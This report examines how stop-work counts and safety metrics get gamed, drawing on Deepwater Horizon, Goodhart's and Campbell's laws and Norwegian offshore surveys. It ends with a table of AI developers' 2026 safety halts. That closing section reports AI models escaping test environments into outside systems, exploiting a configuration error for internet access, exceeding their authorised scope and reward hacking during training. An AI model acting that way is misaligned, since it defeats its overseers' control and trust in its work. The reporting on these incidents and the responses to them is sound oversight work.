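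This pressure seems to have come mainly from the rule and the meetings. Transocean based the safety part of its executives' bonuses on injuries, dropped objects and how severe incidents could have been, not on cards. Those measures were also flawed, since they produced a safety payout of 115 percent for 2010, the year of the explosion. A board committee cut this to 67.4 percent because of the deaths, and after a public outcry the executives gave their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

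About seven months before the explosion, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained in an email that the Board quotes that the company's leading indicators had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". He wondered about asking each rig's manager how many tasks had gone ahead without the required discussion of hazards. He expected them all to answer zero at first, and then to struggle when asked how they knew. To answer properly, they would have to go out on deck and look.

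### Did workers invent entries?

The claim that workers entered false data comes from a New York Times story of 21 July 2010. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (SEJ, 2010), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, credits the story to Ian Urbina. *For BP and Transocean, Signs of Deadly Errors Preceded Explosion* (Behreandt, 2010) repeated the claim the next day. Urbina had obtained a confidential report on the rig's safety culture, which concluded that many workers had entered "fake data" to get around START and that this had distorted the company's view of safety on the rig. Nearly everyone the investigators interviewed thought the system was counterproductive.

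The investigators came from Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company. The company confirmed to Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned the work. Two investigators visited the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010, about five weeks before the explosion, and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to Parker Waichman. Such interviews can show that workers thought false entries were common, but they can't establish what share of the cards was false.

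The Board drew on the same survey. Its account of the cards described unnecessary observations but not invented ones, so the evidence is stronger for padding than for invention. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because if a card praises a colleague for holding the handrail, nobody can check afterwards whether he did.

The survey was less favourable about the cards than about the safety culture on board, which it rated as "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". Almost everyone felt able to raise a concern and expected rig managers to act on it if they could. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, a commentary on the Coast Guard's investigation, also defended START as a proactive program that the whole industry recognised. One possible explanation is that workers took serious concerns straight to a supervisor and used the cards mainly to satisfy the rule.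 The number of cards would then have shown very little about whether the culture was good or bad.

The Board didn't fully accept the praise, partly because the crew judged the rig's safety by its rate of lost-time injuries, which is a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. Workers also felt they had little influence over anything the rig couldn't fix by itself.

### A right to stop and a danger nobody recognised

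The crew had the right to stop work as well as a daily card to fill in. BOEMRE, the federal offshore regulator at the time, investigated the accident jointly with the Coast Guard. Its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) found that BP (which had hired the rig), Transocean and Halliburton (the cementing contractor) each had a stop-work policy. Every witness who testified knew about the authority to stop work, but nobody used it on the day of the blowout.

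The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well, which the companies had sealed at the bottom with cement. To check the seal, workers lowered the pressure in the well and watched for anything flowing in. The drill pipe showed a pressure of about 1,400 pounds per square inch, which it shouldn't have if the cement was holding. The crew discussed this and ran a second test on a different pipe, where they saw no flow for 30 minutes. They attributed the first reading to a "bladder effect" and concluded at about 7:45 p.m. that the test had succeeded. Oil and gas were soon flowing into the well, but the crew didn't notice until 9:42 p.m., a few minutes before the explosions.

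According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, everyone who later testified or spoke to the commission's lawyers agreed that the bladder effect does not exist. BP's two senior representatives on the rig had accepted the explanation from a Transocean supervisor with no more training in the test than they had. Less than a week after the explosion, one of the representatives was still defending it by email. Pat O'Bryan, a BP vice president, replied with several lines of question marks. He had been visiting the rig during the test, but nobody had asked him about it.

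According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* (2011), the official investigation concluded that the companies had stop-work programs, but it found no evidence that the crew was aware of the multiple anomalies of 19 and 20 April. It still counted the failure to stop as a contributing cause. "Aware" is imprecise, because crew members had spent part of the evening discussing a strange pressure reading. But they lacked some important information. BP's engineers on shore knew that the cement job was unusually risky, and they hadn't stressed this to the people running the test or watching the well. BOEMRE used more careful wording when it found no evidence that anyone on board had identified a risk that would warrant shutting down.

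There had been warnings about this. In March the same crew had taken about 30 minutes to notice a flow into the well. That month, Transocean's rig manager told BP that he had run out of ideas for getting the crew to recognise hazards for themselves. Lloyd's Register wrote that Transocean's crews "don't know what they don't know."

In the earlier formula, a reward for stopping work can raise the share of noticed dangers for which workers stop, and the share of stops they record. It does little about dangers that nobody has noticed. A quota might train people to look harder, but probably for hazards that are easy to describe on a card. The Board observed that schemes like START depend on what workers can readily see, such as missing safety glasses or an untidy deck, while the safeguards against a blowout are often out of sight.

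Giving everybody the right to stop work may have a drawback. A BP manager told the company's investigators that responsibility for drilling safety was more a case of "we are all accountable". Lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, who reported his remark, thought shared accountability could work well for personal safety and for stopping a job, but could leave nobody in particular responsible for the well. For example, BP's standards called for a formal risk assessment of the cement, but nobody on the team seems to have brought this up.

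### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. One was Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Economists had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but it broke down when the authorities tried to use it to control the money supply. Goodhart's law, as he first put it, is that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

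Crews who feel free to speak up tend to record more stops than similar crews who don't. Suppose two crews do equally dangerous work, and their firm starts requiring 100 stops a year from each. The crews make up any shortfall with stops recorded only to meet the quota.

| | Open crew | Timid crew |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted halts recorded in a year | 40 | 10 |
| Count before the quota | 40 | 10 |
| Filler after the quota | 60 | 90 |
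| Count after the quota | 100 | 100 |

Before the quota, head office could have learned something from the difference between counts of 40 and 10. Under the quota, the crews look identical by count, though anyone who read the cards could still tell them apart. The effects of a bonus for each stop would be harder to predict than those of a quota, because the timid crew could end up with the higher count if it wanted the money more.

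Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued more broadly in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programs that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests. Under normal teaching, scores may be a good guide to what pupils have learned, but once teachers aim at the scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

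Under Goodhart's law, we would expect the card total on Deepwater Horizon to be a poor indicator of safety. Campbell's law also covers the harm to the safety meetings, where people talked about the number of cards when they could have discussed hazards. Rewarding halts could do more harm of this kind, because a needless card wastes 15 minutes of one person's time, while a needless halt can idle a whole crew. People may also take the next halt less seriously if the last five were needless.

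Neither law predicts how quickly or how badly a measure will fail. The count may stay useful for years if the reward is small or workers care a lot about doing the job properly.

### Five ways to inflate a count

The evidence from Deepwater Horizon covers two of the five ways of inflating a count, both involving observation cards. The other three are inferences from how firms define and record stops.

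| Method | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial stops | A crew halts a lift to pick up a glove | Documented for cards, inferred for halts |
| Splitting one stop into several | A crane fault stops one lift, and three people each file a card | Inferred |
| Relabelling routine delays | A crew waiting for a spare part records a safety stop | Inferred |
| Stopping when it costs nothing | A crew calls a safety time-out ten minutes before lunch | Inferred |
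| Inventing entries | A worker reports correcting somebody who was never there | Reported for cards, inferred for halts |

A crew could use most of these methods without lying. Suppose it has 10 genuine stops in a month. It files three cards each for two of them, which adds four to the count. It also records six waits for equipment as safety stops and calls five time-outs just before breaks. The count is now 25, and every card refers to something that happened.

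Relabelling may offer the most room to inflate the count. If the water utility had paid for safety stops, each two-person crew could have claimed dozens of its ordinary handovers a year as stops without changing how it worked. Network Rail's managers relabelled injuries to keep a count down, so managers could plausibly relabel delays to push one up.

The argument for counting stops is that a firm gives something up when it halts a job, so stops that involve no sacrifice weaken that argument most. A crew with a target to meet will naturally stop when this disrupts work least, such as when the crane is already out of service. The extra stops will then be the weakest evidence of what the firm would do under pressure.

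Inventing a halt is probably harder than inventing an observation. A stopped job usually has several witnesses and leaves a gap in the work log, while the person who reported an observation may be the only one who knows whether it is true. So a firm that rewards halts should probably expect more padding and relabelling than invention.

### The case for quotas

A reasonable defence of quotas is that reporting is a habit and people need practice. A new worker may not know what is worth reporting, and a required card gives him a reason to look around and time to write. If everyone has to file one, nobody stands out as a complainer. Handovers at the water utility were easy partly because one more attracted no attention. A quota also gives a nervous worker an excuse to speak up, much as a duty to stop does.

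Transocean's rig manager came close to this view when he wrote that workers would only follow their supervisor's lead "until they get used to identifying" hazards for themselves. But his crew already had a daily card to fill in, and he still thought they needed more help. He believed that nothing could replace supervisors who asked questions and made people think.

A quota can work as training even if it ruins the count as a measure. Suppose the timid crew in the example learns from the practice and begins to record 30 warranted halts a year instead of 10. The firm now hears of three times as many dangers, which may well justify the 70 filler cards. But the count is still 100, as it would have been if the crew had learned nothing, so a firm that uses a quota for training needs other evidence of whether it is working.

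The main worry is that rewarding a high count may lower the quality of reports. This seems to have happened on Deepwater Horizon, where workers complained that needless cards obscured real concerns. But this is only one rig, and the survey came after the rule was in place. A better test would compare reports from similar crews with and without a quota, rated by assessors who don't know which crew wrote which report. Some construction companies already rate the quality of pre-job briefs in much this way. The test would also have to run long enough to show whether a habit lasts once the quota ends.

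A quota for halts is harder to defend than a quota for observations. START accepted cards about good practice, so a worker who saw nothing wrong all day could still fill one in honestly. A crew that has to stop four jobs a month can't meet its quota honestly if only two jobs are dangerous. It has to halt safe work, relabel a delay as a stop or invent one. If better planning then leaves only one dangerous job a month, the crew will need three false or needless stops instead of two.

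## Can a count be designed so that it is harder to game?

A firm can make a stop-work count harder to game, mainly by collecting other information alongside it. Five remedies look promising, but each addresses only some of the distortions and gives people something new to manipulate. Nobody seems to have tested them on stop-work counts, so the evidence for them comes mostly from related measures such as injury rates and safety inspections.

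### Record what happened after the stop

Most padding is easier to spot if stop-work cards also record how the manager responded, what the firm fixed and how long this took. Three cards about one crane fault will show the same repair, and a card about a halt to pick up a glove will show none. A crew that relabels a wait for a spare part as a safety stop will have to write that the problem ended when the part arrived.

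Lamar University's toolkit has assessors look for managers with a record of supporting workers who stop a job. Its long list of possible leading indicators doesn't include a count of stops. Among other methods, assessors interview 20 to 45 people about safety culture in general, depending on the size of the facility. The suggested questions include whether interviewees have ever used stop-work authority or seen others use it, whether contractors feel comfortable using it, and whether managers will support them "even if you are wrong".

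The question about being wrong matters because a mistaken stop leaves nothing to fix. If a firm judged stops only by the repairs that followed, a worker who halted a safe job in good faith would look much like one padding the count. The firm could record mistaken stops separately and note whether the manager thanked the person, as the Kitt Peak policy requires.

Following up every stop takes time, and a longer form could discourage people such as the water crews from stopping at all, so it would be better for the supervisor to fill in the follow-up. The interviews also take time. The toolkit suggests scheduling them an hour apart, which at a large facility would take one interviewer more than a working week.

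Managers can evade this remedy by marking a problem as fixed when it isn't. The toolkit has some sensible defences against this, though it proposes them for actions that follow accident investigations and audits, not stops. An independent person must verify each fix before it counts as complete, and the record must describe the work done. Anyone who extends a deadline needs a reason and approval. Assessors follow about ten actions to completion.

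The choice of statistic also affects how easily a measure can be gamed. Suppose a site fixes eight problems in two days each and leaves two difficult ones open for three months. If it counts only completed fixes, its average is two days, and finishing the difficult ones would make that average worse. The site should also report how many problems are still open after, say, 30 days.

### Audit jobs that went ahead

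Better records of stops would still leave out the dangerous jobs that nobody stopped. To find those, a firm has to examine a random sample of the jobs that went ahead and judge which ones somebody should have stopped. Airlines can do this for nearly every landing because aircraft record their approaches, but most other firms would have to send someone to watch the work.

Suppose 5,000 jobs went ahead in a year, and assessors examined 200 of them and found 10 that warranted a halt. That is 5 percent, which suggests about 250 such jobs in the whole year, though an estimate based on only 10 cases is imprecise. If workers also made 60 warranted halts that year, the firm can estimate *f* in the earlier formula, the share of warranted halts that happened, as 60 ÷ (60 + 250), or 19 percent.

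| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs going ahead that warranted a halt | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| Number of these among 5,000 jobs | 250 | about 120 to 450 |
| Share of warranted halts that happened | 19% | about 12% to 33% |

Even this rough estimate lets the firm be fairly confident that workers stopped no more than about a third of the jobs they should have, which it could not have learned from the count of 60 stops alone. The firm still can't tell whether it missed 150 dangerous jobs or 400, but auditing four times as many jobs would roughly halve the width of the interval. If assessors looked at 800 jobs and found 40 that warranted a halt, the estimate would still be 250, with an interval of about 180 to 340.

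These intervals account only for sampling error, not for assessors' mistakes. Most jobs are safe, so even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimate a lot. If assessors wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe jobs, about four of the 10 flagged jobs would be false alarms, and correcting for them would lower the estimate from 250 to about 150. Assessors can also overlook dangers, especially if they have the same training as the crew. An assessor who believed in the "bladder effect" would have accepted the result of the pressure test on Deepwater Horizon.

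A good audit would hide the stop-work records from the assessors and have two of them rate some jobs independently, to see how often they agree. If assessors find a dangerous job, they have to stop it. The firm should then record it as a job that would have gone ahead, because counting it as a stop would inflate the crew's own stop-work count.

Crews may work more carefully while an assessor is watching, and a manager who knows about a visit can reschedule an awkward lift. Random, unannounced visits reduce both problems, but visits are hard to keep unannounced offshore because an assessor usually has to arrive by helicopter.

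The closest measure in common use is the High-Energy Control Assessment, in which observers look for serious hazards and check whether each has a direct control. Bayona and colleagues compared this measure with later injuries. Oguz Erkal and colleagues found that 26 percent of the 72 companies in their survey had such a program, up from 20 percent a year earlier. But first-line supervisors and safety staff collected most of the data, and a supervisor who decides whether his own crew should have stopped has a reason to say no. Some companies send observers in pairs, which helps if one of them comes from outside the crew's chain of command.

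### Compare the count with an anonymous survey

An anonymous survey can help explain why a count has changed, because workers can say without giving their names whether they feel able to stop a job. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), which regulates safety on Norway's offshore installations, has run a large survey of the people who work there every other year since 2001. The survey is part of RNNP, Havtil's project on trends in risk.

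The latest survey ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025 and received 6,349 answers (Havtil, 2026). Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the main report in Norwegian, gives the average response to each statement. For both positive and negative statements, 1 is the best answer for safety and 5 is the worst.

| Statement, translated and shortened | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 |
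|---|---|---|---|
| My colleagues stop me if I work unsafely | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| I feel pressure not to report injuries or incidents that could spoil the statistics | 2.33 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| I find it uncomfortable to point out breaches of safety rules | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| In practice, production comes before health and safety | 2.70 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Reports of accidents or dangerous situations are often doctored | 2.87 | 2.61 | 2.57 |

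Of these five statements, only the one about pressure not to report improved by a statistically significant amount between 2023 and 2025. Norwegian offshore workers are fairly sure that their colleagues would stop them (top row), but much less sure that the written reports are honest (bottom row). If they are right about both, a count based on those reports could be a poor guide to how readily people step in.

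An average of 2.57 is still on the better side of the midpoint, so it doesn't mean that most workers think reports are doctored. Workers know more about their own colleagues than about what happens to a report after somebody files it, and those who don't know may choose the middle answer, which would pull the average towards 3. The statement about colleagues covers only the easier kind of intervention, in which one worker corrects another. It doesn't cover whether a contractor would halt a client's job.

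A site's own survey results are more useful than national averages for checking its count. Havtil's *RNNP Spørreskjemakartleggingen 2025* (2025), a presentation inviting workers to take part in the survey, promises a separate report for every installation and contractor with more than 25 responses. If a site's stop-work count doubles while its workers report more pressure to put production first, its managers should suspect that the count is padded or that the work has become more dangerous. If the count halves while the survey answers stay good, safer work or fatigue with the forms is a more likely explanation than fear.

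The survey can't show how many stops are missing, and its averages can change for reasons unrelated to stopping work. In 2025, people who had been through a reorganisation that greatly affected their work scored 2.39 on the statements about speaking up, compared with 1.98 for those who hadn't been through one. This fits the fears at Network Rail, but it also means a site's score could worsen after a merger even if its managers treated stops as before.

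The results also depend on who answers. Participation is voluntary, according to Havtil's *RNNP survey questionnaire* (2025), and the response rate was about 26 percent. Contractors' staff gave two-thirds of the answers but were somewhat underrepresented relative to the hours they worked, and they may have the most to lose by stopping a job. Most of the improvement since 2023 came from mobile installations such as drilling rigs, whose workers also gave a larger share of the answers than before.

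Havtil's survey is probably hard for one company to game, because the consultancy Safetec runs it for the regulator. A firm's own survey would be easier to influence, since managers could tell workers that a bad score would harm the site, or hand out the questionnaire just after a bonus. No survey can reveal a danger that workers don't recognise. Five weeks before the explosion on Deepwater Horizon, nearly everyone told the investigators from Lloyd's Register that they could raise a concern.

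### Keep the count out of pay and league tables

This remedy reduces the motive for gaming, whereas the first three help to detect it. If nobody gains or loses from the number, workers and managers have less reason to raise or lower it.

The American Petroleum Institute separates indicators in a similar way in Recommended Practice 754, a standard for refineries and chemical plants first published in 2010. The standard covers process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions) and divides indicators into four tiers.

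| Tier | What it covers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | Public reporting and comparison |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public reporting and comparison |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure outside its safe limits | The site's own use |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management, such as whether people finish training on time | The site's own use |

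The division makes sense because a release above a set quantity means much the same at any plant, while whether an inspection is overdue depends on the schedule the plant set for itself. A plant with an ambitious schedule could look worse than one that rarely inspects anything. Stop-work counts have the same problem, because Kitt Peak's policy and the American offshore rule would produce very different totals from the same events. By this reasoning, a stop-work count belongs with the indicators for a site's own use. Automatic shutdowns would usually fall under Tier 3, so a site that followed the standard would also avoid adding them to workers' stops.

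Many companies already keep safety figures out of pay. In the survey by Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 45 of the 72 companies tracked injury rates or similar figures without attaching money to them, and 24 attached money. Some of those 24 said workers became reluctant to report injuries and near misses when their leaders' pay depended on the result. One respondent described the reaction to a minor injury as "sending in the cavalry". Another company stopped basing pay on its recordable injury rate and then saw reported injuries rise sharply, which it took as a sign of more honest reporting.

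Some of the same companies said they had spent more on prevention because the injury rate affected pay, for example by hiring athletic trainers to help workers avoid strains. A firm that removes the link to pay might lose that incentive, and people could easily ignore a stop-work count that affects nobody's pay or reputation. Two companies had instead tried basing managers' bonuses partly on the number of safety activities. This avoids rewarding managers for hiding injuries, but it encourages them to pad the count, as a quota does.

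Removing the formal incentive also leaves the informal ones, such as the reprimands and bad shifts that people feared at Network Rail. Clients can bring the pressure back too, since companies that didn't tie safety figures to pay still used them in bids and when clients screened contractors. A contractor that promises its crews the count is only for learning may find that promise hard to keep when a client asks for the number.

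Even when a firm sets no target for a score, a target for the number of assessments can bias the sample. Several companies carried out High-Energy Control Assessments but deliberately didn't use the score, because they feared that people would aim for it and spoil the data. Yet some firms set targets for how many assessments people had to complete. An observer who is short of the target may choose easy jobs to assess, and the sample will then no longer represent the firm's work.

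### Use records that crews and managers don't control

A stop often leaves traces outside the safety system. A crane may log each lift, a permit system shows when a job was suspended, and a dispatch office may record when it sent a second crew. Comparing these records with the stop-work cards can reveal stops that nobody reported. It can also reveal invented stops, because a lift that supposedly stopped for half an hour should have left a gap in the crane's log.

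A firm with two lists of stops can estimate how many stops are missing from both. Suppose a crane crew filed 30 stop-work cards in a year. An analyst goes through the long pauses in the crane's log, asks the crew about them, and concludes that 50 were safety stops. Twenty of these 50, or 40 percent, also appear on the cards. If the cards include the same share of all stops, the true total is 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75, and 15 stops appear on neither list.

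This works only if being on one list makes a stop no more likely to be on the other. In practice, a two-hour halt will probably appear on both lists and a two-minute halt on neither, so the true total is likely to be higher than 75. The method is best at showing that a count is badly incomplete. The firm also has to pay somebody to interpret the pauses, since a log doesn't show whether work stopped for safety or for a long lunch.

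Instruments can also measure how long a crew takes to respond to danger, which stop-work cards do not record. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board treats well kicks, which are unplanned flows into a well, as a possible real-time indicator. Pressure and flow data can show when a kick began and when the crew responded. On Deepwater Horizon in March 2010, the gap was about 30 minutes. A long gap suggests that the crew is slow to notice danger, a problem that neither an incentive to stop work nor a survey of the crew's willingness to speak up would reveal.

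A log is independent only if the people being judged can't influence it. Engineers choose where to set the alarms, technicians can bypass a sensor, and a company can decide how long to keep its data. A contractor may own the crane and its log. Workers may also come to see the logs as surveillance, particularly if managers use them to ask why a job took so long. A crew that has to account for every pause could stop less often.

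Even a regulator depends heavily on companies for data. In Havtil's table of sources for RNNP, the industry is the main source for 10 of the 20 kinds of incident, including gas leaks. Havtil's own databases are the main source for six, including well incidents and work accidents, and the other four come from both. Havtil checks the companies' data against its incident register and other databases, which makes it harder for a company to leave out an event Havtil already knows about, but an event that nobody has told Havtil about is much harder to find.

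RNNP also shows that independent sources can disagree. According to Havtil's *RNNP 2025 press release* (2026), more than 40 percent of workers thought that poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Their ratings had improved somewhat since 2023, but the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations, measured in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Both results could be right, because the survey and the backlog figures cover different periods. The installations also spent more hours on maintenance in 2024 and 2025, which workers may have noticed more than the backlog. Still, someone who saw only the survey would have had a very different impression of how maintenance was going from someone who saw only the backlog.

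Havtil calls this approach triangulation, meaning that it judges trends by several kinds of measurement at once. It admits that combining them into one conclusion is difficult in practice. This is not a serious drawback for a firm trying to improve, because a disagreement between two sources is a good reason to inspect the equipment. It is a much bigger problem for a client or regulator that has to decide whether the firm is safe enough.

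### Learning and holding a firm to account

The remedies work best when a poor result has few consequences. Workers will describe a mistaken stop more honestly if nobody will use it against them, and assessors will find more dangerous jobs if the site's manager isn't trying to steer them away from those jobs. But clients, regulators and the public want the number so that they can hold the firm to account, and they can't do that unless a poor result has consequences. Those consequences give the firm a reason to improve the number by whatever means are easiest.

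The companies in the survey by Oguz Erkal and colleagues seem to have noticed this conflict. In the 2024 edition, 55 percent of companies surveyed their workers about safety climate, but a year later only 19 percent used the results as a performance measure. The rest seem to use the surveys mainly to find problems. Workers probably answer more honestly as a result, but a client can't use their answers to choose a contractor.

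Even a tool designed for learning can come to be treated as an exam. In Lamar University's toolkit, the assessor marks each interview question "yes", "partial" or "no", and a spreadsheet turns the marks into a percentage, which is coloured green if it is above 85. The colour helps a manager see where to look first. The toolkit advises interviewers not to send the questions in advance, to prevent managers from preparing their crews. But if a client began to ask for green scores, managers would have good reason to do so.

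One compromise is for outsiders to judge a firm by events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and large leaks, while the firm keeps the stop-work count for its own use. Recommended Practice 754 follows roughly this approach. However, the public measures are mostly lagging indicators, and the events they count are too rare to distinguish most firms from one another.

Alternatively, an outside auditor could check how the firm handles stops without grading it on how many there are. The auditor could choose 20 stops at random, check whether the firm fixed the problems, and speak privately to the people who stopped the work. A firm could still prepare for the visit, but it would have to fix problems and treat people decently for at least some of the year, which is better than inventing cards. An audit would cost far more than asking for a total, and the auditor would need the power to see records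 that the firm would prefer to keep private.

The toolkit's conditions for using leading indicators show how hard the problem is. A company is ready to use them only if it already complies with all relevant regulations and has a "genuine desire" to prevent accidents, beyond wanting to avoid prosecution. These conditions are reasonable for a company that wants to learn about itself, but a regulator most needs a reliable measure for the companies that don't meet them.

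## What halts have AI developers disclosed, and what must they disclose?

AI developers have held models back for safety reasons since at least 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Such announcements became common in 2026, and nearly all of the halts disclosed by early December came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Different ways of counting the same disclosures give totals of 10, 17 or 21 halts, and they also change which company has the most.

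### Where work on a model can stop

A developer first pretrains a model by training it on a huge collection of text and other data. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in software "environments" and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Staff test the model throughout this process and may use it in their own work before anyone outside the company can. The developer may also release the model in stages, first to selected testers and then to the general public.

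Managers can halt work at any of these stages. They can postpone a training run (one continuous process of fitting a model on a computing cluster), or stop one partway and discard the last few days of training. They can also remove staff access to a model, or block its release temporarily or permanently. Sometimes tests have to stop too, because testers may give a model tools and weaken its safeguards to find out how much damage it could do.

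A halt rarely stops all of a developer's work. When OpenAI kept its largest planned RL runs on hold in August, it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The statement "OpenAI paused training" can therefore be true even if much of its training continues.

### OpenAI's halts

The first halt OpenAI disclosed over the summer concerned a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a limited group of staff were using the model when it began to get around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within. The company's tests had not caught this behavior. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that can pause a session, and then restored limited access. It published this account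 on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, and didn't say how long the halt had lasted.

A larger group of halts followed an incident that month, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists several of these halts. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let this work resume case by case. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold.

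OpenAI was also holding back its Astra model. OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, has a "critical" level for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August, and a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

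By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the critical level but had safeguards strong enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the large RL run had restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

Another pause began about three weeks later, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dated the incident to 20 September and quoted OpenAI as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for other ways out of its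 restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted a statement in which OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which is consistent with a start on 20 September.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This makes it the closest case in the 2026 record to a worker stopping a job, though management presumably made the decision.

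### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic disclosed six halts in a single post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. A month earlier, the company had reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. In response, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor when the post came out.

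The other three halts happened earlier. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview, which was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April, it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were building them faster than they could check them. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. That spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features until they had met set criteria.

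The public therefore learned about the February halt six months late. Anthropic was also slow to notice some of the problems that led to the later halts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

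Anthropic also held back its Mythos model. In April it called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and in October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had withheld the model from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead by doing so. Both statements appear in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of the company.

The best-known halt is Anthropic's delay of its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a set of voluntary measures on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (its learned settings) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

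Reporters described this halt differently. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote of a delay to the model, while the summary attached to the article called it a delay to the model's release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, used "release" in the headline and "training" in the text. Someone counting paused training runs and blocked releases from headlines could count this event as either or both.

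The confusion is understandable because Anthropic was also holding back releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* said the pause covered only some models and would last until Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse improve. The narrower version seems more likely, since Tech Trenches notes that two updated models had come out on 9 November.

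### Meta and the doubtful cases

In September, ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Meta's chief executive had cited the company's delay of a model in its Muse series, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The table below includes this case because Meta gave a safety reason, but the length of the delay isn't clear.

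In three other cases, the developer's reason for holding back a model is missing or unclear:

- Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News (2026) reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model*. Google doesn't appear to have given a safety reason. A company may also drop a model because it performs badly or because a better one is nearly ready.
- Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model called Model 2 and no plans to release it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions no safety reason for this decision.
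- The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 seems to have involved the US government. Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpenAI in Stop-and-Go US Traffic*, welcomed an arrangement between the two "to get Fable 5 out". If officials had blocked the model, this was closer to a regulator's stop order than to a halt by the developer.

### The halts disclosed in 2026

Each row is one decision, placed by the date on which the public first heard about it.

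| First disclosed | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Anthropic | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public | February to June | Yes |
| 20 July, OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted behavior that tests had missed | Not given | Yes, with limited access |
| 7 August, Axios | OpenAI | Some training, some evaluation and the release of Astra | Possible critical cyber capability | Several weeks | Cleared for release on 1 September |
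| 18 August, OpenAI | OpenAI | Running advanced models with tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Varied | Case by case |
| 18 August, OpenAI | OpenAI | RL training of models intended for release | To secure and monitor research systems | Two weeks | Yes |
| 18 August, OpenAI | OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | To test safeguards first | Start date not given | Yes, on 28 August |
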